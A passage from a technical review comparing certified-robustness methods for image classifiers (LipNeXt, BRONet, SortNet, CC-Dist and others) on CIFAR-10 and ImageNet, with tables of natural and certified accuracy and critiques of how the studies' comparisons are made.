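In one of the rankings, an older design called Sandwich came first with an average rank of 2.021, and the study's own LDLT-R came second with 2.715. The difference of 0.694 is just above the threshold for significance. The study's abstract instead emphasises accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL. Both results can be true, but the comparison with SLL leaves out the strongest rival. Average ranks also have a weakness, because winning by 0.1 points counts as much as winning by 10.

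### LipNeXt and the effect of scale

In their 2026 network LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues replace convolutions with shifts. They prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter moves the image, possibly with its sign reversed. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. The computation is light enough to train networks with billions of parameters.

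On CIFAR-10, the results depend on size and data:

| Parameters | Generated images | Natural accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt leads BRONet by 2.6 points at 36/255. A LipNeXt of about BRONet's size leads by only 0.6 points, so most of the 2.6-point lead comes from scale. The advantage of the design is clearer at 108/255, where the smaller LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.4 points.

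The larger network does worse than the small one at a radius of 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset, and training on generated images largely solves the problem. Smaller networks tend to underfit instead. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that fitting the training data is generally harder for these networks than generalising from it. A larger model can therefore help or hurt, depending on the radius and the amount of data.

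Hu and colleagues say AOL is the only network that beats LipNeXt at 108/255 without generated images, but their table shows that SLL does too, with 47.1%.

ImageNet has over a million training images, and there the gains from scale are more consistent. The table gives natural and certified accuracy:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
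| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 8 points at radius 1. The only model they compare against at that radius is a LiResNet with about a fortieth of the parameters, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the design and how much from the size. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points without generated images and by 0.5 points if BRONet uses them. BRONet with generated images has slightly higher certified accuracy than the LipNeXt with a billion parameters, although its natural accuracy is lower.

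Each LipNeXt row also covers two networks, because Hu and colleagues trained one for each test radius, with a maximum training radius of 1.5 times the test radius. No single network in the table has both 57.0% natural accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

To save compute, they tested the effects of width and depth on a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes. The billion-parameter configuration has 51.7% natural and 30.0% certified accuracy at radius 1 on this subset, compared with 40.2% and 21.1% on all 1,000 classes. Removing classes adds 8.9 points of certified accuracy, more than the improvement over LiResNet. Even the narrowest 32-layer network in this experiment, with a quarter of the width, reaches 22.9% on the subset, higher than the two-billion-parameter network's result on the full dataset. A table that left out the number of classes would therefore wrongly rank the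 narrow network above the two-billion-parameter one.

The comparison is fair within the subset. At a fixed depth of 32 layers, each widening that roughly doubled the number of parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points. At a fixed width, going from 32 to 128 layers added only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

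### SortNet and the L-infinity norm

The same certificate works for L-infinity if L measures both input and output changes in that norm. An input change of δ can lower one logit by Lδ and raise another by Lδ, so the certified radius is M/(2L). It is difficult to build a good network with a small L. The Lipschitz constant of an ordinary linear neuron is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which grows quickly with the number of inputs. A neuron that computes the L-infinity distance between its input and a stored vector has a constant of at most 1, because changing every input value by up to δ can't change the distance by more than δ.

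SortNet belongs to this family of specialised architectures. De Palma compares its published results with those of networks trained through interval bounds, again with natural accuracy first:

| Benchmark | SortNet | IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% / 40.39% | 48.94% / 34.97% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% / 56.94% | 68.06% / 56.18% | 81.55% / 64.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% / 18.18% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
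| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.79% / 9.54% | 15.96% / 6.13% | 28.17% / 13.96% |

At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 4.87 points higher than CC-Dist's, and its natural accuracy is almost the same. The margins of error for certified accuracy in De Palma's repeated runs are at most 0.85 points, so seed variation can't plausibly explain this lead. On the other three benchmarks, SortNet is far behind CC-Dist and performs much like plain IBP, except that its certified accuracy on ImageNet64 is 3.4 points higher than IBP's.

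De Palma quotes SortNet's results instead of retraining it, so the tuning and training budgets differ. At 8/255, a better verifier couldn't raise the CC-Dist network's certified accuracy to SortNet's, because certified accuracy can't exceed adversarial accuracy. The CC-Dist network's adversarial accuracy is 36.80%, which is 3.59 points below SortNet's certified accuracy. Retuning is also unlikely to close the gap, since the best network from the 2026 search has a certified accuracy of 35.74%.

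De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the problem lies in the networks themselves or in the current ways of training them for verification. An adversarially trained CNN7, which is also a ReLU network, has an adversarial accuracy of 41.62%, slightly above what SortNet certifies. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere below this figure, because the verifier certified none of the 500 images tested.

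CTBench's ranking therefore leaves out the best known option at 8/255. Adding SortNet would require tuning it under the same budget, but certifying it would take almost no compute.

Mao and colleagues also justify restricting CTBench to L-infinity by saying that no scalable deterministic method exists for other norms. This is reasonable for interval bounds, which fit L2 balls poorly, but too broad for deterministic methods in general. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, gives deterministic L2 certificates on ImageNet, while CTBench's largest images are 64 × 64 pixels. De Palma likewise describes Lipschitz-constrained networks as very effective for L2. These L2 certificates don't replace the L-infinity certificates in CTBench, because an L2 radius of 36/255 on ImageNet guarantees an L-infinity radius of less than 0.1/255.
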